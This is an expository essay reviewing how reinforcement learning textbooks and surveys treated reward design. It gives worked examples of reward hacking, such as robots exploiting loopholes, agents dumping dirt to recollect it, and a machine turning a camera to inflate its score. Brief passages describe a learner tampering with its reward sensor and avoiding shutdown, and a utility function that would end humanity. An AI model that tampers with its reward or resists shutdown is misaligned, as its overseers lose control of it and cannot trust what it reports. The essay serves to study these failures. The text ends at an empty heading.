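Sutton and Barto's advice to reward the goal and not the steps towards it was not universal. Two years before their book appeared, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996) recommended rewarding the steps as well, and gave no warning about doing so. Two later works paid more attention to objectives that go wrong. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2010) discusses machines that follow a request literally but not as intended, and Kober, Bagnell and Peters's *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (2013) describes a loophole that two of them encountered with their own robot.

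### Rewards along the way

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore wrote for readers who knew machine learning but not reinforcement learning. They call the promise of the field "beguiling" because a person could program an agent by reward and punishment "without needing to specify how the task is to be achieved". They present this separation of what from how as a benefit of the method, whereas Sutton and Barto make it a rule that a designer can break. Kaelbling and colleagues say little about choosing the rewards. Their opening example is an imaginary exchange in which the agent receives 7 units, then −4, then 5, and they don't explain what any of these rewards is for.

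*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* gives its advice on rewards in the conclusion, in a list of ways to make large problems learnable. It recommends giving agents "local" rewards "whenever possible". If the designer can work out which direction leads towards the goal, rewarding each step in that direction can greatly speed up learning. It cites Matarić's experiment with puck-collecting robots as evidence. It also recommends splitting a big task into smaller ones and rewarding each of those.

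A designer who followed this advice literally could make the mistake that led Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle program to ride in circles two years later. Kaelbling and colleagues mention a different drawback of building in extra knowledge, which is that it takes more effort and insight from the designer and makes the system "less autonomous".

One design in their survey limits the damage from a bad subgoal. In feudal Q-learning, which Dayan and Hinton described in 1993, an upper learner gives commands to a lower one and rewards it for carrying them out, even when this earns nothing from the environment. Only the upper learner receives the environment's reward. In chess, the upper learner might order the lower one to take the queen. The lower learner earns its reward for the capture, but if the program then loses, the upper learner gets −1 and in time stops giving that order. The lower learner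 can therefore practise capturing pieces without having to decide when a capture is a good idea.

### How to add the rewards up

The clearest warning Kaelbling and colleagues give about objectives is that the best action can depend on how the designer adds up the rewards. In their example, an agent chooses once between three actions and afterwards only collects rewards. Their figures imply that action A earns 2 points on every step from the third onwards, B earns 10 on every step from the sixth, and C earns 11 on every step from the seventh.

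| Way of totalling the rewards | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 steps | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| First 10 steps | 16 | 50 | 44 |
| First 1,000 steps | 1,996 | 9,950 | 10,934 |
| All steps, γ = 0.9 | 16.2 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| All steps, γ = 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.0009 |
| Long-run average per step | 2 | 10 | 11 |

Kaelbling and colleagues write that B is best over 1,000 steps, but by their own numbers C is better in any run longer than 16 steps. The slip doesn't affect their conclusion that designers should choose the method "carefully in any application".

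This warning was more serious in robotics. Kober and colleagues point out that a low discount rate can make a robot's controller unstable, so they call discounted totals "frequently inadmissible in robot control".

In two of the applications in the 1996 survey, the designers chose an objective with care, though Kaelbling and colleagues hardly comment on it. Crites and Barto trained a controller for four simulated lifts to minimise the average squared waiting time, which favours a controller that leaves nobody waiting very long. For example, two passengers who wait 10 and 50 seconds have a lower average wait than two who wait 32 seconds each (30 seconds against 32), but a higher average squared wait (1,300 against 1,024).

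The other application, on which one of the survey's authors worked, is a machine that fills food containers while wasting as little product as possible. A controller designed only to reduce waste would presumably underfill every container, but the task also required that the average weight over a shift not fall below the declared weight, that only a small percentage of containers be under the declared weight, and that none be below a lower minimum. These limits look like trading rules, in which case someone had already worked out how a packer might cheat. In simulation, waste typically fell by a factor of ten, and several factories in the United States then adopted the system.

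### Requests that a machine meets to the letter

In the first chapter of their textbook, Poole and Mackworth discuss what a designer must settle before writing a program. They warn that people usually specify problems badly, and that a machine cannot fill the gaps "arbitrarily". A trading agent asked for all the information about resorts that may have health issues could return everything it has about every resort, which would include all the information the user requested. Similarly, a delivery robot that has to take all the trash to the garbage can might take everything in the room.

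If a robot told to take all the trash can't reliably tell trash from belongings, taking everything is sensible, because it may be the only way to guarantee that no trash is left. This failure requires only some uncertainty and an instruction containing the word "all", while the failure of Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner depends on its designer overlooking that it can dump dirt.

Suppose a room contains 20 objects, 6 of them trash, and the robot classifies each one correctly 90% of the time. If it takes only what looks like trash, it has about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of getting all six pieces. If it takes everything, it is certain to get them. A designer could discourage taking everything by giving 1 point for each piece of trash taken and subtracting 1 for each other object taken. Taking everything then scores 6 − 14 = −8, while taking only what looks like trash scores 5.4 − 1.4 = 4 on average.

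Poole and Mackworth supply the ideas for this kind of repair. They tell designers to ask whether missing items matter and whether extra ones do, and add that applications differ in which error they can tolerate. But to bridge the gap between what people ask for and what they want, they look to computers that can draw "commonsense conclusions about the unstated assumptions". Russell and Norvig, and Sutton and Barto, leave that work to the person who writes the performance measure or reward.

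A few paragraphs later, Poole and Mackworth give the amount of trash a robot takes out as an example of a measure of solution quality: "the more trash it can take out, the better". This is nearly the measure that Russell and Norvig warned about, but Poole and Mackworth add no caveat. A robot that could tip the garbage can over could score higher by taking out the same trash again.

Another instruction on the same page, to take out three items of trash, is much less open to this kind of cheating, because a robot with three pieces in front of it gains nothing by making more. Poole and Mackworth include the instruction because users often don't need the best possible solution, and they don't mention this other advantage of a limited target.

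Poole and Mackworth are also more explicit than Russell and Norvig about how much an objective may have to contain. While Russell and Norvig's medical diagnosis system simply aims for a healthy patient, Poole and Mackworth write that a doctor has to consider suffering, life expectancy, quality of life, the costs to patient, doctor and society, and whether the decision would stand up in a lawsuit. These considerations "invariably" conflict, so the doctor has to trade them off.

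### Rewards that come with the environment

Poole and Mackworth introduce reinforcement learning in their eleventh chapter without returning to the problem of the badly specified request. They treat rewards as part of the world, and the agent has to discover them along with the effects of its actions. Kaelbling and colleagues set up reinforcement learning in the same way, which leaves no obvious place in either work to ask whether the rewards are the right ones.

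Poole and Mackworth describe a game on 25 squares. The agent earns 10 for reaching a prize and loses 1 for crashing into a wall. A monster that catches the agent damages it, and the agent loses 10 if it is caught again while damaged. Visiting a repair station removes the damage but earns nothing. Poole and Mackworth explain that this makes the game hard to learn, because the agent has to find out by accident that repair is worth a detour.

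They don't discuss rewarding each repair, which would be an obvious way to help but would create a loophole, since the first attack carries no penalty. If a repair earned 5 points, the agent could repeatedly let a monster damage it and then go to the repair station.

Poole and Mackworth mention teaching an agent a game by rewarding it according to whether it wins or loses, as Sutton and Barto recommend for chess. They use the example to show how hard it is to tell which moves deserve the credit. They make the same point with an owner who comes home, finds a mess and says "bad dog", leaving the dog to work out which of its actions caused the reprimand. The dog could also learn to make its messes where the owner won't find them, but the example is about assigning blame, not about flaws in the punishment.

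### Robots that exploited their rewards

Kober, Bagnell and Peters treat the choice of reward as one of four "curses" of robot learning, along with the large number of joints and sensors, the cost of practice on real machines, and inaccurate models. They devote about a page to reward design and say that writing a reward is often far simpler than describing the behaviour itself, but "surprisingly difficult" to do well.

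"Reinforcement Learning in Robotics: A Survey" (2013) first describes the difficulty in Sutton and Barto's maze exercise, that a robot can't improve if every attempt earns the same return. A table tennis robot rewarded only for winning a match might never win one before it wore out, so the survey concludes that designers frequently need to add intermediate rewards.

They also want the reward to account for harm that the task leaves out. For example, hitting the ball very hard may win points but is likely to damage the robot. Designers may also penalise abrupt changes in the motor commands, partly because simple models of a robot are inaccurate for rapid movements. To that extent, the penalty helps the learning method rather than the robot's owner.

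Kober and colleagues then warn more generally that reinforcement learning algorithms are "notorious for exploiting the reward function" in ways that designers do not anticipate. Their example is ball paddling, in which a robot repeatedly bounces a ball on a racket. If the reward depends on the distance between the ball and the highest point it should reach, in many solutions the robot just lifts the racket with the ball resting on it. Kober and colleagues call these solutions locally optimal, meaning that no small change improves them.

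In a simple version, lifting the racket scores better than any ordinary bounce. Suppose the ball should reach 60 cm above the racket's normal position, and the robot loses a point for each centimetre between the ball and that height, averaged over time. A bouncing ball's average height is two-thirds of its peak, so a robot that bounces the ball to exactly 60 cm loses 20 points. A robot that holds the ball still at 45 cm loses only 15, and a beginner whose ball peaks at 30 cm loses 40. Measuring the distance only at the top of each bounce would remove the loophole, since a ball at rest never bounces.

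The survey's case study is a real robot arm playing ball-in-a-cup, a children's game in which the player swings a ball up on a string and catches it in a cup. Kober and Peters first based the reward on the smallest distance between ball and cup during an attempt. The learner exploited this by hitting the cup with the ball from below or from the side, which is easier than a catch and brings the ball just as close.

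They replaced the reward with one that the robot can earn only at the moment when the ball passes the height of the rim on its way down. At that moment the reward is

r = exp(−100d²),

where d is the horizontal distance between ball and cup. If d is in metres, a perfect catch earns 1, a miss by 5 cm earns 0.78 and a miss by 20 cm earns 0.02. A hit from below earns nothing.

Under the repaired reward, a robot that never gets the ball above the rim always earns 0 and has nothing to learn from, so a person first had to guide the arm through the movement by hand. The robot copied the movement but missed the cup by several centimetres. In five runs of about an hour each, it made its first catch after 42 to 45 attempts and succeeded regularly after 70 to 80. Kober and Peters thus put part of their knowledge into the initial policy, as Sutton and Barto's footnote advises, and part into the reward,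 which specified the direction from which the ball must arrive.

Measuring the reward caused trouble as well. Cameras tracked the ball, and when they lost it, somebody had to correct the reward manually.

Kober and colleagues add that learners exploit faults in simulators in the same way. If a simulated robot can get more reward by using an error in the physics, the learner will find the error, and the resulting policy may fail on the real machine. This can happen even when the reward is exactly right. They suggest adding some noise so that a policy can't depend on fine details of the simulator, though this may also rule out some very precise policies that would have worked.

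They cite the 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, but only for the idea of using extra rewards to signal how close a learner is to success. Their discussion of goal specification leaves out the paper's formula for adding such rewards without changing which behavior is optimal. They see more promise in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations, and they report successes with off-road driving and walking robots. But they warn that the designer still has to choose the features from which the method builds the reward, and that this may take much the same insight as writing the reward by hand.

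### The three works compared

| Work | Year | Guidance on the objective | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaelbling and colleagues | 1996 | Reward steps towards the goal and parts of the task; choose carefully how to total the rewards | Three actions that change rank with the method of totalling |
| Poole and Mackworth | 2010 | One paragraph on badly specified problems; rewards treated as given in the introduction to reinforcement learning | Resort search; trash robot |
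| Kober and colleagues | 2013 | About a page, plus a case study; learners exploit rewards in unforeseen ways | Ball paddling; ball-in-a-cup |

All three works contain some advice about objectives, but only the robotics survey warns that a learner will exploit a faulty reward. It bases this warning on a failure its authors had seen. The difference may come from the survey's later date or from its subject.

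This small sample of three works leaves out Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997), Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (1996), Szepesvári's *Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) and the collection *Reinforcement Learning* (2012), edited by Wiering and van Otterlo. Any of these might treat the subject differently, so the three works show only that a student in this period could read a standard work on reinforcement learning and learn how to use rewards but not how they go wrong.

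## How the advice defined the problem of a wrong reward

Russell and Norvig, like Sutton and Barto, based their warnings about faulty objectives on four assumptions. They assumed that someone outside the agent sets its objective and that the agent pursues it rationally, so a bad result is the designer's mistake. They also assumed that the agent doesn't control the source of its score and that designers can correct mistakes by writing down the outcome they really want. These assumptions fit some of the books' own examples better than others, and several researchers before 2015 worked from different assumptions.

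### An outside authority sets the objective

In 1995, Russell and Norvig called for an objective performance measure "imposed by some authority". They identified this authority as "we as outside observers", who have to choose a measure for each agent because no single measure suits all agents.

More than one person can have a stake in that choice. In the two-square vacuum world, a machine that keeps driving back and forth over a clean floor gets as many points for clean squares as one that stops after cleaning both. An owner who looks only at the floor has no reason to prefer either, but a neighbour downstairs would much prefer the one that stops because it makes less noise. Even if the measure counts noise, someone still has to decide how to weigh it against clean squares, and whether the neighbour has a say.

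Sutton and Barto suggest that their can-collecting robot might get a negative reward when "somebody yells at it". This lets anyone in the office penalize the robot, and they may disagree about what it should do. One person may yell because the robot took a full can, and another because it blocked the corridor on its way to an empty one.

Even in chess, where the rules decide who has won, someone has to tell the program how much a draw is worth, and that depends on the situation. The rewards that Sutton and Barto call "natural", +1, 0 and −1, put the value of a draw exactly halfway between a win and a loss. Suppose a program can force a draw or play on with a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. Under these rewards, playing on is worth −0.2 and the draw 0, so the program takes the draw. Some tournaments award 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw, so playing on there is worth 1.2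 points and the draw only 1. A player who needs only a draw to win a match should take it even with a 70% chance of winning the game.

### A rational agent and a mistaken designer

Russell and Norvig write that what is rational depends on four things: the performance measure, everything the agent has perceived, what it knows about its environment, and the actions it can perform. They say we "cannot blame an agent" for missing something it could not perceive, or for not doing something it was unable to do. In their example, a man acts rationally when he crosses the Champs-Élysées to greet a friend, even though a cargo door falls from a passing airliner and crushes him.

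That passage does not discuss blame for a bad measure, but its definition of rationality leads to a similar conclusion. The definition takes the measure as given, so a vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt to collect it again is as rational as the pedestrian. The warning in the 1995 footnote is therefore addressed to "those who establish performance measures".

The same chapter calls an agent autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. Russell and Norvig contrast this with a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. A more autonomous agent would notice that the ball was gone. But autonomy in this sense covers only what the agent knows about the world. A vacuum cleaner can learn from experience where the dirt tends to be, or that its suction sometimes fails,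 but not that dirt collected is the wrong measure, because the measure is not one of its beliefs.

A designer can blame the reward only if the agent is good at maximising it. Suppose a chess program takes 34 points of material and loses. If the reward for each point is 0.1, losing this way earns more reward than winning with few captures, so the reward is at fault. If the reward is 0.01, winning earns more. The program has then failed to maximise its reward, and the designer should look for a fault in the learning, such as too few games. A designer who assumes the agent is rational may rewrite a reward that was not causing the trouble.

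### Where the reward comes from

Sutton and Barto place the source of the reward outside the agent, with everything else the agent can't change at will. The reward computation defines the agent's task, so it must be beyond the agent's "ability to change arbitrarily". Otherwise the agent could "simply decree" that it had received its reward, and every task would be trivial.

This rule covers how a designer should describe a task, but it does not protect a real sensor from the agent. The sensor is part of the environment the agent acts on, so an agent that cannot set its reward directly may still be able to interfere with the sensor that measures it.

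Suppose a ceiling camera watches a room of 100 dirty squares, and a cleaning machine earns one point after each of 1,000 steps for every square that looks clean. A machine that alternates between sucking and moving finishes the room in 199 steps and scores 90,100. Suppose the machine can also push a lever that turns the camera towards a clean wall, and the camera's software then counts all 100 squares as clean. A machine that pushes the lever on its first step scores 100,000. It took an ordinary action and the environment responded with more reward, as Sutton and Barto's definition requires, so the machine did not set its reward directly.

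*Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* describes the general case, in which a sufficiently good learner changes its reward sensor to always report the maximum and then avoids being shut down or changed back.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) points out that reinforcement learning can accommodate theories that explain the effects of addictive drugs and of electrical stimulation of the brain. Drug users cannot feel a reward simply by deciding to, so Sutton and Barto's boundary still holds, but they can act on the body chemistry that produces the reward.

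Sutton and Barto allow designers to draw the boundary between agent and environment in different places for different purposes. In one exercise, they ask where it belongs when a person drives a car. The driver's actions could be presses on the accelerator, turning forces on the tyres, muscle twitches or choices of destination. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these, or whether the choice is free.

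This choice matters for safety. The learning agent in the can-collecting robot makes only high-level choices, so it cannot touch the sensor that checks for empty cans. If a designer later lets the same learner control the arm, it may be able to block that sensor. The sensor lies outside the agent in both designs, so a designer cannot detect this change from the definition alone.

### Stating and measuring the outcome

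A designer who follows the books' advice must be able to measure the outcome as well as describe it. Russell and Norvig had doubts about this in 1995, when they wrote that a floor's cleanliness is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

Random checks are a partial answer. Suppose an inspector visits the 100-square room at unannounced times and looks at 10 squares chosen at random. If 80 squares are clean, the inspector will find 8 clean ones on average, so the expected score is correct even though only a tenth of the room is checked. The machine can't raise its score by cleaning only the squares that will be checked, because they can't be predicted. If the inspector always looked at the 10 squares nearest the door, the machine would learn to clean those.

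Describing the desired outcome is hard. *Reward is not enough (2022)* discusses a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness with bad results. A designer can add constraints to the reward or the kitchen, but this takes an intelligent person outside the system to impose them. If the family gets new utensils, a parakeet or a toddler, that person must check whether the old constraints still work and write new ones if they don't. The designer's work therefore continues as long as the kitchen keeps changing, whereas the textbooks describe a designer choosing the reward before the agent starts.

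### The case for the textbooks' assumptions

Even so, these assumptions make clear that the designer is responsible. If a vacuum cleaner dumps dirt, its designer can't dismiss this as a malfunction, and knows what to change. The assumptions also suited most of the systems the books describe. A backgammon program that can only choose between legal moves can't tamper with the dice or the result, so it can't alter how it is rewarded, in practice as well as by definition.

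Keeping the reward fixed also simplifies the mathematics. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises some of the field's habits but explains why researchers adopted them. The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, in which the next situation and reward depend only on the present situation and the agent's action. Every such process has at least one best policy that always chooses the same action in the same situation, and there are efficient methods for finding one. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem on safe shaping also needs a fixed original reward, because without one there would be no best policy to leave unchanged.

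Singh and colleagues describe reinforcement learning theory as "completely insensitive to the source of rewards". A learning method works the same way whether its reward comes from the result of a game, a thermometer reading or hunger. They count this as a strength, but also as a weakness because it postpones the question of where good rewards come from.

The advice is also easy to use. A student can list an agent's actions, look for a sequence that scores well without producing the desired outcome, and change the measure if they find one. This check would have caught both the dirt dumping and the pointless captures, and no rival approach of the period was as simple for a beginner.

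### Inferring the objective from behaviour

In 1998, Russell proposed that a machine could observe behaviour and work out which reward would explain it, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), he suggested that it could help to model human and animal behaviour, for which rewards are hard to specify.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Its two motivations, as quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), were to model how people and animals learn and to build an agent that can "behave successfully in a particular domain". Ng and Russell argued that a reward is often a shorter description of behaviour than a policy, which has to cover every situation.

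Suppose a chess player declines to take a queen because the capture would lower the chance of winning from 60% to 52%. As in the earlier example, the capture would lower the expected result by 0.16 and gain 9c, where c is now the value the player puts on each point of material for its own sake. If the player chose correctly, 9c is at most 0.16, so c is at most 0.0178. Each such refusal puts an upper limit on c without anyone having to write down a reward.

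The same applies to cleaning. Suppose a person who can dump dirt cleans both squares and stops. Their objective can't be to collect as much dirt as possible, because they could have collected 500 pieces instead of 2 by dumping dirt and cleaning it up again. But if the person can't dump dirt, the same behaviour fits both that objective and a clean floor. An agent that wrongly learned to maximize dirt collected would start dumping dirt as soon as it could.

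Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of 0 for everything fits any behaviour, because no policy can then be better than another. Ng and Russell worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is best, and proposed choosing one that makes the expert's behaviour beat the alternatives by a wide margin. In the chess example, the margin is 0.16 − 9c. It is 0.07 at c = 0.01 and 0.16 at c = 0, so of these two values the rule selects c = 0, which describes a player who cares only about winning. But at c = −0.1 the margin is 1.06, which would imply under this rule that the player dislikes taking queens. The designer therefore has to restrict the rewards under consideration, which leaves part of the problem of choosing a reward unsolved.

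Mistakes cause another difficulty. If the player takes the queen after misjudging the position, a method that assumes optimal behaviour will infer that c is at least 0.0178, attributing the error to a preference for capturing queens.

Arora and Doshi see an advantage in learning a reward rather than a policy when conditions change. Even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a learned policy unusable, while a learned reward still applies, but only if the method has found a suitable one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 proof that a reward will transfer if the method has seen the expert in environments that respond to actions in sufficiently different ways, even if the observations don't identify the reward completely. For the vacuum cleaner, this would mean watching people with and without the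 ability to dump dirt.

Inverse reinforcement learning replaces the written objective but can keep the other assumptions. A person outside the machine still supplies the evidence, and an agent can then treat the inferred reward as fixed. A later version of the idea, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), has the agent treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, to be interpreted in the setting for which the designer wrote it. The paper notes that designers check a reward against the situations they have in mind, and that the same reward may produce unwanted behaviour in new ones.

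Russell and Norvig's Exercise 2.5 is a good test of this idea because the amount of dirt collected and the reduction in dirty squares always give the same score. A machine that later gains a dump action should therefore consider both interpretations of the score.

| Behaviour | Score if the designer meant dirt collected | Score if the designer meant fewer dirty squares | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
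| Clean both squares and stop | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dump and suck for 1,000 steps | 500 | 0 | 250 |

A machine that treats each reading of the reward as equally likely and maximises the average will still dump dirt. To avoid this, it has to be cautious as well as uncertain about the reward. If it chooses the behaviour with the better worst case, it cleans both squares and stops. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this kind of risk-averse planning.

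Russell and Norvig themselves later rejected the idea of putting a definite purpose into a machine. In their fourth edition, they call for machines that pursue human objectives while knowing that they are uncertain what those objectives are. They also acknowledge that almost all the book's technical material still assumes fixed objectives.

### Giving the agent a different goal from its designer's

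Singh, Barto and colleagues take an approach that conflicts with the advice in Barto's textbook. They separate two functions that Sutton and Barto's chess example treats as one. The fitness function scores the agent's whole history by what the designer wants or evolution selects for, and the agent learns from the reward function. The best reward function is the one that produces the highest average fitness across a range of environments, and it need not resemble the fitness function.

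They tested this with a simulated agent on a six-by-six grid, divided into four rooms. One corner held food and another held water, in different places for different agents. The agent gained a point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry, and eating kept hunger away for a single step. Water earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each for lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

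| Agent's condition | Fitness per step | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on fitness alone penalised a hungry agent for being thirsty. Fitness was highest when this penalty was 0.04. Some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agents drank too much and ate too little, the kind of failure Sutton and Barto warned about.

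In a second experiment, food was inside two boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so the agent could not gain fitness during that time. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a smaller penalty while a box was half open, which taught it to open boxes before there was anything to eat. An agent with the best reward based on fitness alone could only start learning once food appeared.

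Both experiments reward a subgoal, but the researchers kept a reward only if it led to high fitness. A reward with a serious loophole would have scored badly and been rejected. This check covers only the environments and agents in the test. For example, if thirst no longer prevented eating, the trips to the water would waste time.

Real agents have limits, and a designer can benefit from giving a limited agent goals that differ from the designer's own. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) starts from this finding and develops a way to improve the agent's reward while the agent is running. Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), describes reward design as something for "bounded agents". For example, a robot that considers only its next reward will not head for a distant door unless it gets a small reward for each step closer, whereas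 a robot that could plan the whole route would gain nothing from the extra reward.

On this view, a reward is bad if it leads the agent to do badly by the designer's standard, so a gap between the reward and the designer's goal isn't necessarily a mistake. But the designer has to get that standard right. If the fitness function counted dirt collected, the search would pick whichever reward led the agent to collect the most dirt, even if the agent did so by dumping dirt and collecting it again.

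### A utility function that minimises suffering

Near the end of their 2010 edition, Russell and Norvig treat a badly chosen utility function as a danger to humanity. MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, quotes the passage in its 2013 post *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*. The passage lists three ways an AI system could pose a greater risk than ordinary software. The system may misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that is not happening. Its utility function may be wrong, or its learning may lead to behaviour that nobody intended.

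The example of the second risk is a utility function that minimises total human suffering over time. People will find ways to suffer "even in paradise", so the best decision under that function is to end the human race as soon as possible. The longer quotation in *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* refers to Chapter 17, which contains the grid world. An agent that loses 2 points at every step in that world heads for the nearest exit, even the one worth −1, because staying would lose more points, just as the suffering minimiser ends the human race to stop the total from growing.

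Suppose a year with as much suffering as today is worth −1, and the system can reduce this to −0.01 a year forever. With a discount rate of 0.99 per year, the reduced suffering has a return of −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1. If the system instead kills everyone within a year, its return is minus the suffering in that year, so it prefers this whenever the killing causes less suffering than a year does today. A higher discount rate gives more weight to the future and strengthens the case for extinction. At 0.999, the return for the reduced suffering falls to −10, so the system would kill everyone even if this caused almost ten times as much suffering as a year does today.

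The example is also a problem for Russell and Norvig's rule for the vacuum cleaner, which was to score what one actually wants in the environment. The designer has followed the rule, since suffering is a state of the world and most people want less of it, but has left out the value of people being alive. The third risk also goes beyond the vacuum cleaner example, because a system that develops unintended behaviour may do harm even when its objective contains no mistake.

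Russell and Norvig also report a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, to design friendliness to humans into a system from the start. He accepts that designers may make mistakes and that the system will change as it learns, so he also calls for checks and balances. The textbook's earlier advice relied on the designer to find the right measure.

### Criticism of the boundary and of rewards

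Singh and colleagues call the usual picture of an outside critic giving an agent rewards "seriously misleading" for animals, because an animal's reward signals always arise inside it, for example in its dopamine system. They therefore divide the environment into an external part and an internal part within the animal's body. This is a change of emphasis, since Sutton and Barto had already explained in 1998 that the sensors for hunger and pain belong to the environment even though they are inside the body.

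Abel and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers have concentrated on modelling environments and have no standard model of an agent. They also question the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising a total of rewards can express every goal. They cite work from 2023 showing that a reward based only on the current situation and action can represent a person's preferences only if those preferences satisfy five conditions. One is completeness, which requires the person to be able to rank any two outcomes. They suggest that some things may have no common scale, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and eating breakfast.

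An owner may want a clean floor and a quiet house without having any rate at which one makes up for the other. To follow the advice to write down what one wants, the designer still has to choose a rate, such as one clean square for two noisy steps. The machine will apply that rate in every case, including some where the owner would have refused the trade.

Abel and colleagues list the boundary between agent and environment among the questions that are hard to study without a standard model of an agent, but they do not propose moving the reward into the agent. A standard model of the can-collecting robot might describe its arm, gripper and can sensor together with the program that chooses its actions. A designer could then check, before building the robot, which actions would let it reach its own sensor.

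## Why the advice stayed a design tip

The textbooks' advice about objectives fits into a sentence or two, and the theory still holds if a designer ignores it. Two later studies of how researchers write rewards suggest that most do ignore it. The reasons the advice never became more than a tip are harder to establish. Russell has given his own account of what AI researchers got wrong, but the other explanations are inferred from the books and from how people worked.

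### Rewards for self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. It quotes the advice from both textbooks and shortens it to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Thirteen of the 19 went against this advice, for example by rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane or for steering straight ahead. These habits usually go with good driving, as taking pieces usually goes with winning at chess. But a car that is penalised for changing lanes has a reason to stay in its lane when a pedestrian ahead behaves unpredictably.

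Knox and colleagues examined ten of the papers closely, often by writing to the researchers. Eight added rewards for driving habits, but none of these eight separated the added rewards from the true objective or discussed whether they were safe, although Ng, Harada and Russell had published their formula in 1999.

For nine of the ten papers, Knox and colleagues could calculate the return for a car that stays parked and for one that crashes halfway to its destination. In seven of the nine, the crash had the higher return. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 for a crash. A 10-kilometre trip that ends in a crash halfway then earns 5 − 3 = 2, while the parked car earns 0.

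A reward can rank these two drives correctly and still accept far too much risk. Suppose it gives 100 for completing a 10-kilometre trip, −50 for a crash halfway and 0 for staying parked. If p is the chance of completing the trip, driving beats parking whenever

100p − 50(1 − p) > 0,

which means p above 1/3. At that limit the car crashes once every 10 kilometres. To demand a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to raise the penalty to about 10 million points.

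By this test, none of the nine rewards required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old manages in the United States. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as such a driver would count as acceptable. These are rough estimates, and one of the nine papers concerned a racing video game. The designers also had a reason to keep the crash penalty small, because a learner that drives badly may respond to a large penalty by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true size as the driving improves.

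Eight research teams described how they had designed rewards for training cars to drive, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained a car with it, looked at the result and adjusted the reward until the car drove acceptably.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found the same habit outside driving. Of 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward. They then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to write a reward for the hungry and thirsty agent from Singh, Lewis and Barto's experiment. The participants also chose the learning method.

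The official score was again the number of steps without hunger. Participants could have used this score as the reward, and every available learning method could learn from it, but 29 of the 30 added something to it. Sixteen ended up with a reward whose best policy scored below the highest possible official score in at least one arrangement of the food and water.

One participant gave the agent −0.05 when it was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of these, and 1 when it was neither. This looks sensible, but an agent that stands at the water and drinks all day is hungry and not thirsty, so it earns 0.5 per step without ever eating. Whether that beats fetching food depends on the distance. If thirst always returned after ten steps, which was its average delay in the experiment, the rewards would be:

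| Distance from water to food | Reward per step, fetching food | Reward per step, staying at the water |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 9 steps | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The participant's reward worked when the food was close and failed when it was far away. Across the group, 25 of the 30 rewards worked with the food and water in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked with them as far apart as possible.

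Booth and colleagues recorded what people said while they designed rewards. Most (83%) ranked the agent's four conditions from best to worst and gave them numbers to match. Only 30% remarked that rewards add up over time. The rankings were often reasonable, but people chose each reward by judging a single moment, while the agent would maximise the sum. A designer who gives a chess program 9 points for a queen makes the same mistake.

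Trial and error also fitted the rewards too closely to one learning method. Booth and colleagues checked 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy arrangement. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard methods. In a larger experiment without human designers, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them, then ranked the rewards again after changing the discount rate from 0.99 to 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

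The study is limited to a single task, and an hour is a short time. But the participants had an official score to check their work against, which designers of real tasks often lack. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting to help the learner.

### Russell's account

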